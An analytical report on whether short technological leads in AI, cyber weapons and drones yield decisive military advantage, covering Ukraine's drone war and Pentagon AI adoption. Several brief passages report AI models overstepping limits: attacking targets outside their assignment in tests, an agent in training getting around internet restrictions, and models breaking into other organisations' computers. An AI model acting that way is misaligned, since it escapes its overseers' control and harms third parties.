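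The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that models' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than the earlier trend. In September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In a simulated network, Astra completed an attack through a software supplier, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A simulation cannot show how either model would perform against a well-defended military network, but so large a jump between two models from the same company makes it more plausible that a short lead in cyber weapons could matter.

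Defenders can write a patch (a correction to faulty software) within days, but getting everyone to install it takes much longer. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, which they had stolen from the NSA. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and on 27 June the NotPetya attack used it again. The British and American governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia. A rival had therefore copied an American cyber weapon within 28 days of its publication, and the computers it attacked were still vulnerable 59 days after the patch.

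Organisations can patch software faster when they are required to. From November 2021, an American directive generally gave civilian agencies two weeks to fix newly reported flaws that attackers were already using. Patching power stations and weapons systems often takes longer, because operators have to test a patch before installing it on equipment they cannot easily shut down. If a rival had 10,000 vulnerable machines and patched half of the remaining ones every ten days, 1,250 would still be vulnerable after a month, and an attacker may need only one to get in.

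AI can also help defenders find flaws, so a country with a month's lead could protect its own networks first. But much of the world uses the same commercial software. If an American company fixes a flaw for its American customers, its Chinese customers generally get the patch too, and anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The leader has to choose between fixing a flaw and keeping it to use in attacks, much as Britain had to choose with radar-jamming foil.

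Gaining access to a target's computers also takes time. The United States and Israel apparently spent several years developing Stuxnet, the program that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around the end of 2009. Its makers had to learn how one plant worked and get the program onto computers with no internet connection. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. In February 2022 Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine, but Ukraine's army kept fighting. Better AI could greatly shorten the reconnaissance, but it would help less with isolated networks that somebody has to reach in person.

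Cyber operations show that the deployment lag can be shorter than a month, but they are much weaker evidence that the result would be decisive. An attacker who shuts down an army's networks for two weeks needs forces ready to exploit the outage, and building those forces still takes as long as it always has.

### How long a lead lasts now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one index. First place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026. On a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra shared first place with an Anthropic model on 7 September. Anthropic released another model on 22 September, and it was ahead of both by the end of the month.

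Most of these changes were between American companies, so they are weak evidence of an American lead over China. Epoch estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain, puts the lag at three months in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The strongest downloadable models in September 2026 came from Chinese companies, so three or four months is a rough estimate of the American lead.

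*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri argues from this that giving up safety rules for speed makes no sense if the advantage disappears within months. But a percentage gap is hard to translate into time or military value, and scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy.

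Public rankings may also understate real leads, because companies use their strongest models themselves before releasing them. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. A government that looked only at released models would not know how far ahead OpenAI was.

### Theft, imitation and computing power

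Dotterrer argues that AI ideas spread much faster than those behind earlier weapons. When the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, programmers produced improved versions within weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, combined Western techniques with its own to build a model that rivalled the best American ones in January 2025. Other Chinese companies followed within months. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built because the materials are hard to get, even though the physics is in textbooks.

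A rival could catch up even faster by stealing a model's weights, which are a file that anyone with the right computers can use, whereas copying a fighter aircraft takes more than stolen drawings. Aschenbrenner himself warned that, without much better security, China could steal the weights of an AI that did research and start its own rapid improvement from the same point. The lead would then be roughly the time it took to copy the file and set up the hardware.

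Imitation has limits, though, because a model is more useful to a country that can run more copies of it. The Modern War Institute article counts over 4,000 American data centres and about 400 Chinese ones, and says the largest American AI companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. In December 2025, however, Washington allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which also has more than twice the American capacity to generate electricity. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how a leader might stay ahead, even if the technology spreads fairly freely, by reinvesting its income from AI in more computers. The important lead would then be in hardware, which takes years to build up and is much easier for a rival to see.

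### Surviving nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each warhead. All of these methods need very large quantities of hardware before the attack, the same obstacle that Pimpale found. They could be decisive after a lead of years, but they are poor evidence that a lead of months would be enough.

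Hacking an enemy's nuclear forces would be quicker, but it would have to work almost perfectly. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. At 99.9%, that chance falls to just under 10%, which few governments would accept if the surviving missile could destroy a city. A single flaw in a shared command system might let the attacker disable all the launchers at once, which would improve the attacker's odds. But it would be very hard to confirm beforehand that the flaw was still there and that no launcher could fire without the system.

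The case for deterrence is therefore strong while a lead is short and new. The case is weaker if the rival believes the leader might succeed, because fear of losing its deterrent could alone make the rival act.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that other states know it. They argue that a race on those terms would give a nuclear-armed rival good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finished. This applies the logic of preventive war to a very large and sudden shift in power.

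Advocates of racing would need a reason to expect no such attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be little need to race against it. The leader might work in secret, but energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal the project. Or the rival might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

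Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma over espionage. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up and the race achieves little, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force. Strict security could also mean putting the whole project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

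10p > 2p + (1 − p),

or when p is more than one in nine. With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

The argument is weakest in the value it assigns to winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint to prefer restraint itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because they expect racing to risk war, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power in the winning state. A government confident that it could manage all these risks would reject their payoffs and therefore their argument.

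The argument that a country behind in AI has reason to attack also has limits. Pruet and colleagues find that a country that is permanently behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but more reason if a decisive advantage could arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman cite war games in which players who were behind in AI regularly turned to military force, but this is modest evidence because players do not face the consequences of a real war.

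*Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that portraying AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. The missile gap is a reasonable precedent for this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to live with this danger. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Since every major power could do this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They fear the alternative would be very one-sided. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, they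 compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

Sabotage does not have to do much damage to erase a short lead. A cyberattack that cut power to a training centre for five weeks would wipe out a one-month lead without killing anyone. This makes the threat of sabotage fairly believable, but it also makes attacks tempting when the leader may not be seeking dominance.

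The proposal depends on states detecting a rival's project in time, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or serving ordinary customers. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary might find it almost impossible to see important advances inside a small data centre. States would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is difficult when progress comes in many small steps. Sabotage would work less well once a state had copied its model to many sites, so a rival that feared acting too late would have reason to strike early.

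*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the proposal, names strategic competition as a likely reason for taking risks with control of the AI. In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed instability among the main security problems of advanced AI. They warned that governments' beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as the technology, and that a misjudgement could lead to pre-emptive action even if nobody ever builds such a system. The German and British misreadings of 1909 were similar, but an attack on a data centre would be harder to reverse than an order for battleships.

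### Weeks given up in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These delays were substantial, since first place typically lasts about seven weeks. Evidently, either OpenAI and Anthropic did not think a few weeks would decide the contest, or they feared their own systems more than falling behind. But they acted only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so the pauses are weak evidence of what either would give up without such an incident.

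On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government agreed to slow its own AI development, and President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

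## 2022–2026: Drone adaptation in the war in Ukraine

Of the weapons now in use, small drones come closest to deployment within weeks. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies relied mainly on artillery and used drones to find targets. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts Russian fire that year at 40,000 to 60,000 shells a day and Ukrainian fire at 5,000 to 7,000. Ukraine needed a cheap weapon to make up for its shortage of shells, and from early 2023 it turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones. An FPV drone is usually a small four-rotor aircraft with an explosive strapped underneath, which a pilot flies into the target using video from its camera.

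*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) estimates that drones caused less than 10% of front-line casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. The estimate relies partly on an interview with a Ukrainian drone commander, who may have overstated the effect of drones, but few observers doubt that they now cause a large share of deaths.

### From complaint to replacement

Ukraine's state purchasing system largely stopped working in the first weeks of the invasion. A contributor to War on the Rocks recalls having to buy underwear and socks for an entire battalion. The government let units buy what they needed, often with money from charities, and many began dealing directly with the makers of their drones.

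A typical change starts when pilots notice that their drones keep losing contact near a certain village. A technician tries a different radio or antenna, and if that helps, the manufacturer builds it into the next batch. According to the Modern War Institute, some manufacturers put QR codes on their drones so that soldiers can reach a support team by scanning them. Larger units also have their own workshops. The Azov Brigade, for example, prepares drones in a village house with 3D printers and soldering irons.

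Ukraine's government removed several of the usual steps between a new design and a contract. The army can accept a drone or jammer after a joint test, or after only reviewing the manufacturer's performance claims, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure*. Manufacturers also write their own technical specifications. For small drones and jammers, the manufacturer's certificate replaces the state's quality checks, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. Soldiers therefore discover some faults in combat that inspectors would once have caught. An army can accept such faults in a single-use drone that costs a few hundred dollars, but hardly in a fighter aircraft.

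Since about the start of August 2025, units have also ordered drones from an online marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence. They choose the equipment, and the state signs the contracts and pays. In the marketplace's first two weeks, 12 brigades ordered nearly 7,000 drones. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency (2025) reported that delivery took less than two weeks and was more than four times faster than the standard procedure. The standard procedure must therefore have taken up to about two months. According to LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026), 486 units had joined a year later and had received more than a million drones.

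### What takes weeks and what takes longer

| Step | Reported time |
| --- | --- |
| Deliver equipment already in stock | 9 days on average |
| Learn to use AI-assisted features | 30 minutes to a day |
| Train a pilot for an ordinary drone | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Fit a guidance kit to a new drone model | Several weeks to a month |
| Copy an enemy's hardware | A matter of weeks |
| Replace outdated software, sensors and radios | Every 6 to 12 weeks |

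These times measure different things. The nine days reported by LB.ua start when a unit orders an already-built drone, so they exclude design and production. The six to twelve weeks come from *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a report for RUSI, a British defence institute, based on drone inspections and interviews with operators and manufacturers. This is how often a drone needs updating to stay effective, and engineers may need more or less time to produce each update. The training time for ordinary pilots comes from a RUSI guest commentary. The other three figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers.

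No source gives the total time from a front-line request to widespread use, but adding up some of the steps gives a rough minimum. If fitting an existing guidance kit to a new model takes three to four weeks, delivery takes nine days and an experienced pilot learns the system in a day, the total is 31 to 38 days. That is a short deployment lag for a modification, but it assumes that the kit, the drone, the factory and the pilot already exist.

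Radio changes can be even more urgent. Arsen Zhumadilov, the head of Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency, said in August 2025 that units may need drones tuned to one frequency today and another tomorrow. A drone that spends two months in the purchasing system could be useless by the time it arrives.

Airframes change less often. Bronk and Watling call the airframe the constant but least important component of a drone. Manufacturers can print new parts and rearrange modular frames, but physics limits how much this can improve a design. A longer range requires a bigger battery, which makes the drone heavier, so it needs stronger motors, which drain the battery faster. A few such improvements can make the drone too expensive to use in large numbers.

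### Jamming and the fibre-optic cable

A radio-controlled drone needs one signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The jammer has an advantage in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is close to it and far from the pilot. Pilots can switch to frequencies the jammer does not cover, until the enemy finds those too.

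Russia had the stronger jamming early in the war. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* summarises a 2023 RUSI report, which found at least one major Russian jamming system for every ten kilometres of front. The monthly figure of 10,000 covers drones lost to all causes, of which jamming was an important one. During 2023 both sides shrank their jammers from truck-mounted systems weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, which could protect a single vehicle or a few soldiers.

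Engineers then developed fibre-optic drones, which do not need a radio link. Each drone carries a spool of very thin glass cable that unwinds behind it and transmits commands and video. Jammers have no effect on these drones, and detectors that pick up radio signals cannot detect them. The pilot also keeps a clear picture when flying low, behind hills or inside buildings.

| Step | Who led | When the other side matched it | What the leader gained |
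| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine, early 2023 | Probably autumn 2023 | A substitute for scarce shells |
| Dense jamming | Russia, 2022–23 | Gradually, during 2023 | Heavy Ukrainian drone losses |
| Fibre-optic drones in numbers | Russia, August 2024 | Mid-2025 or later | Control of supply roads in Kursk and elsewhere |

Espreso dates the first recorded Russian use of fibre-optic drones to March 2024. Kyiv did not think it needed them at first, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. In August Ukraine invaded the Russian region of Kursk, and Russia began using the drones there in larger numbers. The Ukrainian force depended on one supply route between the cities of Sumy and Sudzha, so the drones always had targets. A Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent that "our logistics just collapsed" (*As Russia's fiber optic drones flood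 the battlefield*, 2025). Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025.

Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, finds that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio for this war. The ratio may partly reflect which attacks people chose to film. Russia also dropped guided bombs, launched repeated infantry assaults and brought in North Korean troops, so the drones did not cause the losses alone. Still, these new drones, which few Ukrainian units could counter, evidently made Ukraine's exposed position much harder to hold.

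Ukraine had an example to copy, since one of its drone units was already examining a captured Russian fibre-optic drone, as SOFX reported in *Russia Deploying Fiber Optic Drones in Kursk*. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine had experimented with fibre-optic control since 2022 but struggled to scale up production, and that Russia increased its output from November 2024. If they are right, Russia was ahead in the field despite Ukraine's lead in testing, because Russia's deployment lag was shorter.

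A drone team in Ukraine's Achilles regiment received its first fibre-optic sets towards the end of the winter of 2024–25, almost a year after the first recorded Russian use. In March 2025 the commander of another drone regiment thought only about one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using them effectively. Sutea says the contest had become less one-sided by mid-2025, and that the government approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months. But according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister promoting drone production, admitted around July that Russia had still scaled the technology better. Russia's lead in numbers therefore lasted at least about ten months.

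In *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (Roche, 2026), an engineer says that the difficulty was increasing production, not designing the drone. Most of the cable came from China. A spool can weigh five kilograms, so manufacturers had to build larger frames with stronger motors, and the drones could carry less explosive. Pilots also had to learn how to avoid snagging or snapping the cable. Ukraine could probably have caught up sooner if officials had taken the first Russian attacks more seriously, but it would still have been short of cable.

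Both armies have responded by hanging nets over roads, firing shotguns at approaching drones and using sound sensors to detect them. None of these defences works reliably, and some Russian pilots have flown drones under the nets. But fibre-optic drones are slower and less agile than ordinary ones, and sunlight on the discarded cable can reveal where the pilots are.

### Guidance without a pilot's signal

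The other main way to counter jamming is to have the drone finish its flight without the pilot. Once the pilot locks on to a target, software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. Some systems can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the 200 to 300 metres that a small jammer usually protects. Russian engineers had considered this approach but chose cable because automatic targeting needed more expensive hardware and was often less reliable than a good pilot.

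CSIS reports that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% reduces the average number of drones needed per hit from 6.7 to 1.3. CSIS itself says one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews rather than controlled tests, and manufacturers have an interest in them. CSIS found that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so drones with it succeed only about twice as often as those pilots do. A drone can also count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without destroying it.

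The first purchases were also too small to change the war, even if the software made each drone much more accurate. In 2024, Ukraine made more than 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-assisted ones. If 2 million drones each had a 15% chance of hitting something, and the software raised this to 75% for 10,000 of them, Ukraine would have gained 6,000 hits on top of 300,000, or 2%.

Both sides still depend on pilots. In August 2026, Steckler (2026) found that every unmanned system in the war needed at least one pilot, in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper that repeats the CSIS figures. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules for drones, called talk of swarms "overstated". The best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and more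 capable models take too long to decide. Small drones also cannot carry the extra sensors, computers and batteries that would help in fog, smoke or woodland.

A drone's software may give its owner a longer lead than its hardware does. Enemy engineers can copy a frame or an antenna in weeks, but Ukrainian developers encrypt their guidance programs. One widely used system also requires a PIN before each mission, so a soldier who captures the drone cannot use its targeting. CSIS says encryption significantly slows copying but does not estimate by how much.

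### Millions of drones

Ukraine went from its first FPV attacks to making millions of FPV drones in about two years. Kostiuk and colleagues put its annual output in the tens of thousands in 2023, and Ukrainian companies made more than 2 million in 2024. Ukraine and Russia both now make millions of unmanned systems a year. In *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 500 Ukrainian drone manufacturers, up from seven at the start of the invasion.

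If "tens of thousands" means 50,000, annual output grew fortyfold in a year, which implies a doubling time of about 2.3 months. At that rate, a country with a month's lead would have made about 36% more drones than its rival, compared with 19% at the growth rate of the wartime proximity fuze. The starting figure is a guess, so the result is rough, but it suggests that a month's lead matters more for cheap drones than for most other weapons. A 36% advantage is still much smaller than the advantage of a few to one that Gubrud thought might be enough for a surprise attack.

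Ukraine also relied on Chinese factories, which already made motors, batteries and chips in huge numbers for civilian drones. Ukrainian workshops could assemble these parts into weapons. Growth this fast is possible only while someone else can supply the parts. By 2025 money had become another limit, because the government could afford only about a third of what the whole Ukrainian arms industry could make.

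Russia needed even longer to build up production of the Shahed, a much larger attack drone that Iran designed. It first used Iranian-made Shaheds against Ukraine in September 2022, and by early 2023 it had arranged to make them in Tatarstan. Russian-made copies appeared by that summer. Russia first launched 6,000 long-range drones in a month, including cheap decoys, in July 2025. Reaching that scale took more than two years, even though Russia had a finished design, Iranian help and strong reasons to hurry.

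### Leads during a war and before one

Neither side has turned a lead in drones into a decisive advantage, even though some of these leads lasted much longer than a month. One reason is that most fibre-optic drones fly only 10 to 25 kilometres, so they can cut supply roads near the front but cannot reach the factories and headquarters that sustain the war. Longer-range drones face deeper defences. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate that about nine in ten Ukrainian strike drones fail to reach their targets.

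Local gains can add up, however. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), new Russian drone tactics helped Russia's army advance on several important towns. Russia copied some of Ukraine's organisation as well as its equipment. It created Rubikon, a centre that combines research, testing and training with its own combat units. Rubikon has grown to about 5,000 people, according to Columbia University's international affairs school (Columbia SIPA, 2026).

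A lead in peacetime could be worth more or less than the leads in this war. Ukraine and Russia adapt quickly partly because they are already fighting. Their factories are running, their pilots see every day what works, and they can examine the other side's wreckage. A country at peace would learn much less about a rival's new drone, so the rival might keep its lead for longer. The country would also probably have few nets, jammers or gun crews in place on the first day of a war. But the rival, also at peace, could not test its drones against a real enemy, and it might discover only after attacking that their radios were easy to jam.

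Ukraine, already at war with Russia, launched a surprise attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025. Its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near several bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. The drones were fairly ordinary, and Ukraine's advantage came from secrecy and about 18 months of preparation. This suggests that a cheap weapon can threaten crisis stability even when neither side has a technological lead. Any country that leaves bombers in the open now has to consider such an attack.

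The war also provides little evidence of how quickly a peacetime government could imitate Ukraine. Steckler argues that an existential threat removes many political and bureaucratic obstacles to new weapons, but not industrial shortages or the difficulty of making systems work together.

### Who is learning from the war

Other countries and armed groups have begun to copy what they see in Ukraine. Sutea cites reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army have fibre-optic drones. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) describes Loke, a Swedish anti-drone system that Saab and the Swedish armed forces developed and evaluated in 84 days in early 2025 by combining proven parts. Loke guarded a NATO air base in Poland from April to September 2025. The article also says that American engineers rebuilt a captured Shahed with their own guidance and put it into service. Britain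 committed £4.5 billion to drones in February 2024.

In comments reported by Forces News in *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Bronk warns Western armies against relying heavily on drones, citing the problems Ukrainian forces have had with them. Drones dominate the front in Ukraine partly because neither side's air force can control the sky above it, which might not be true in a war involving NATO.

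It is harder to show that the war has sped up an arms race between the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that wars like this one are likely to accelerate competition in military AI, because they demonstrate new capabilities and help them spread. They point to knowledge exchange among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But they rely on case studies and qualitative judgements, and they stress that these judgements concern the direction of an effect, not its size. China and the United States would probably be investing in military AI anyway, and nobody has measured how much of that spending the war caused.

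Kempkey and colleagues also give an example of how easily the war's influence can be overstated. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Reports appeared in 2025 that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but by then the attacks had been increasing for years. They add that such groups have so far acquired human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

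## 2025–2026: The American attempt to field military AI fast

The United States has tried to speed up its weapons programmes without the pressure of an invasion. In the second half of 2025 the Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, a notoriously slow process for deciding what the armed forces needed. It also began replacing its programme executive offices, which sometimes split responsibility for a single weapon, with executives who each control a whole group of related weapons. Congress put parts of two reform bills into the defence act for 2026.

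Previous administrations had tried similar reforms. Steckler quotes an Army report on the attempts between 1960 and 2009, which found that study after study recommended much the same changes and achieved "only minor improvements". Steckler expects the latest reforms to have drawbacks too. Companies could at least learn from the old process what the military wanted, and the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, so fewer people now have more work to do. Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee speed either. The F-35 fighter has had a single programme office since 2001 and has still had more than a decade of delays.

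### The 30-day target

Pete Hegseth went further in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". The memorandum set up seven projects, including one for drone swarms, another for software agents that help manage battles, and a third for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had to report progress monthly and give its users a demonstration within six months.

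Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a schedule with AI companies that "enables" deployment of the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models in future. A model that arrives on day 60 therefore breaks no order, though its maker might do worse in the next competition. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a stricter rule, under which the models must reach the forces within 30 days.

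The target is easiest to check on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly twice the target time, reaching the platform eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored article, a Google manager says that a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, arrived on the day of its public release. He says this was possible because Google uses software, rather than separate data centres, to keep government work apart from other customers' work. If he is right, the target is realistic for a company whose models the platform already runs.

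Adding a new supplier took much longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and in June the company expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Even then it ran version 5.4 of OpenAI's Terra model, with 5.6 promised "soon", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former official attributed some of the delay to the work staff must do before a model can go on the platform: finding computing power for it, keeping track of each user's security conditions, assembling the data it will use and anticipating what people will ask.

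GenAI.mil had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month, according to a Google executive quoted by Nextgov. But the average user entered about ten prompts a month, based on Hegseth's June figures of 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts, which AFCEA reported. Some people presumably used it all day, while many others had probably tried it a few times. Google's own staff describe most of the work as administrative.

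### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's best-known military AI program, Project Maven, began in 2017, long before Hegseth's strategy. Its purpose was to bring AI to American forces, at first mainly by having computers find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting system, which combines data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map and draws a box around each possible target. An operator who selects a target can compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack. Previously, staff had to transfer the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

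According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the increase to 5,000 to one anonymous official, quoted in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so that figure should be treated with some caution. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

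The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, published running totals in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *The First 29 Days* (2026) and a fact sheet dated 6 April. The averages below use those rounded totals.

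| Period in 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February–12 March | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| 13–28 March | About 5,000 | About 310 |
| 29 March–6 April | About 2,000 | About 220 |

Even if Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, American forces never came close to striking that many. Aircraft, bombs and a shrinking list of worthwhile targets probably limited strikes more than processing capacity did. Only about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets struck were "dynamic" targets, which forces engage in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day. A fivefold gain in processing clearly did not increase strikes fivefold, though the extra capacity could still have helped commanders choose better targets or freed staff for other work.

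Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. He compares the target count with the bombing statistics of the Vietnam War, which poorly indicated who was winning. American officials disagreed. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that his forces had met their objectives of destroying Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry. Hegseth called the campaign "a capital V military victory" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*).

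Caine and Steckler are partly judging different things, since a bombing campaign can destroy its targets without settling the conflict. Later events favour Steckler. At the April ceasefire, Iran still had its highly enriched uranium underground. *US forces will be hanging around Middle East after Iran ceasefire* (Noury, 2026) reports that Hegseth hoped Iran would hand it over voluntarily but warned that the United States might otherwise take it by force. On 14 July, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) showed video of new American strikes on Iran.

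Maven gained a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget, as a program of record, only after an order of 9 March 2026, nine years after the project began. Its language model, Claude, spread faster. In November 2024, about 15 months before the war, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring it to classified networks.

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use then conflicted with its demand for speed, because Claude was the one advanced model that Maven's users already had. Hegseth's memorandum had also ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily switch on other models,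 because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. A federal judge ruled against the designation in late August.

### Eight barriers

Steckler, a researcher and former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows military AI. His paper sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war, according to Steckler |
| --- | --- | --- |
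| Technical problems | Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and posing as trees | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | Gives way after a difficult start |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade drone's aircraft and another its munition | Speeds up quickly |
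| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
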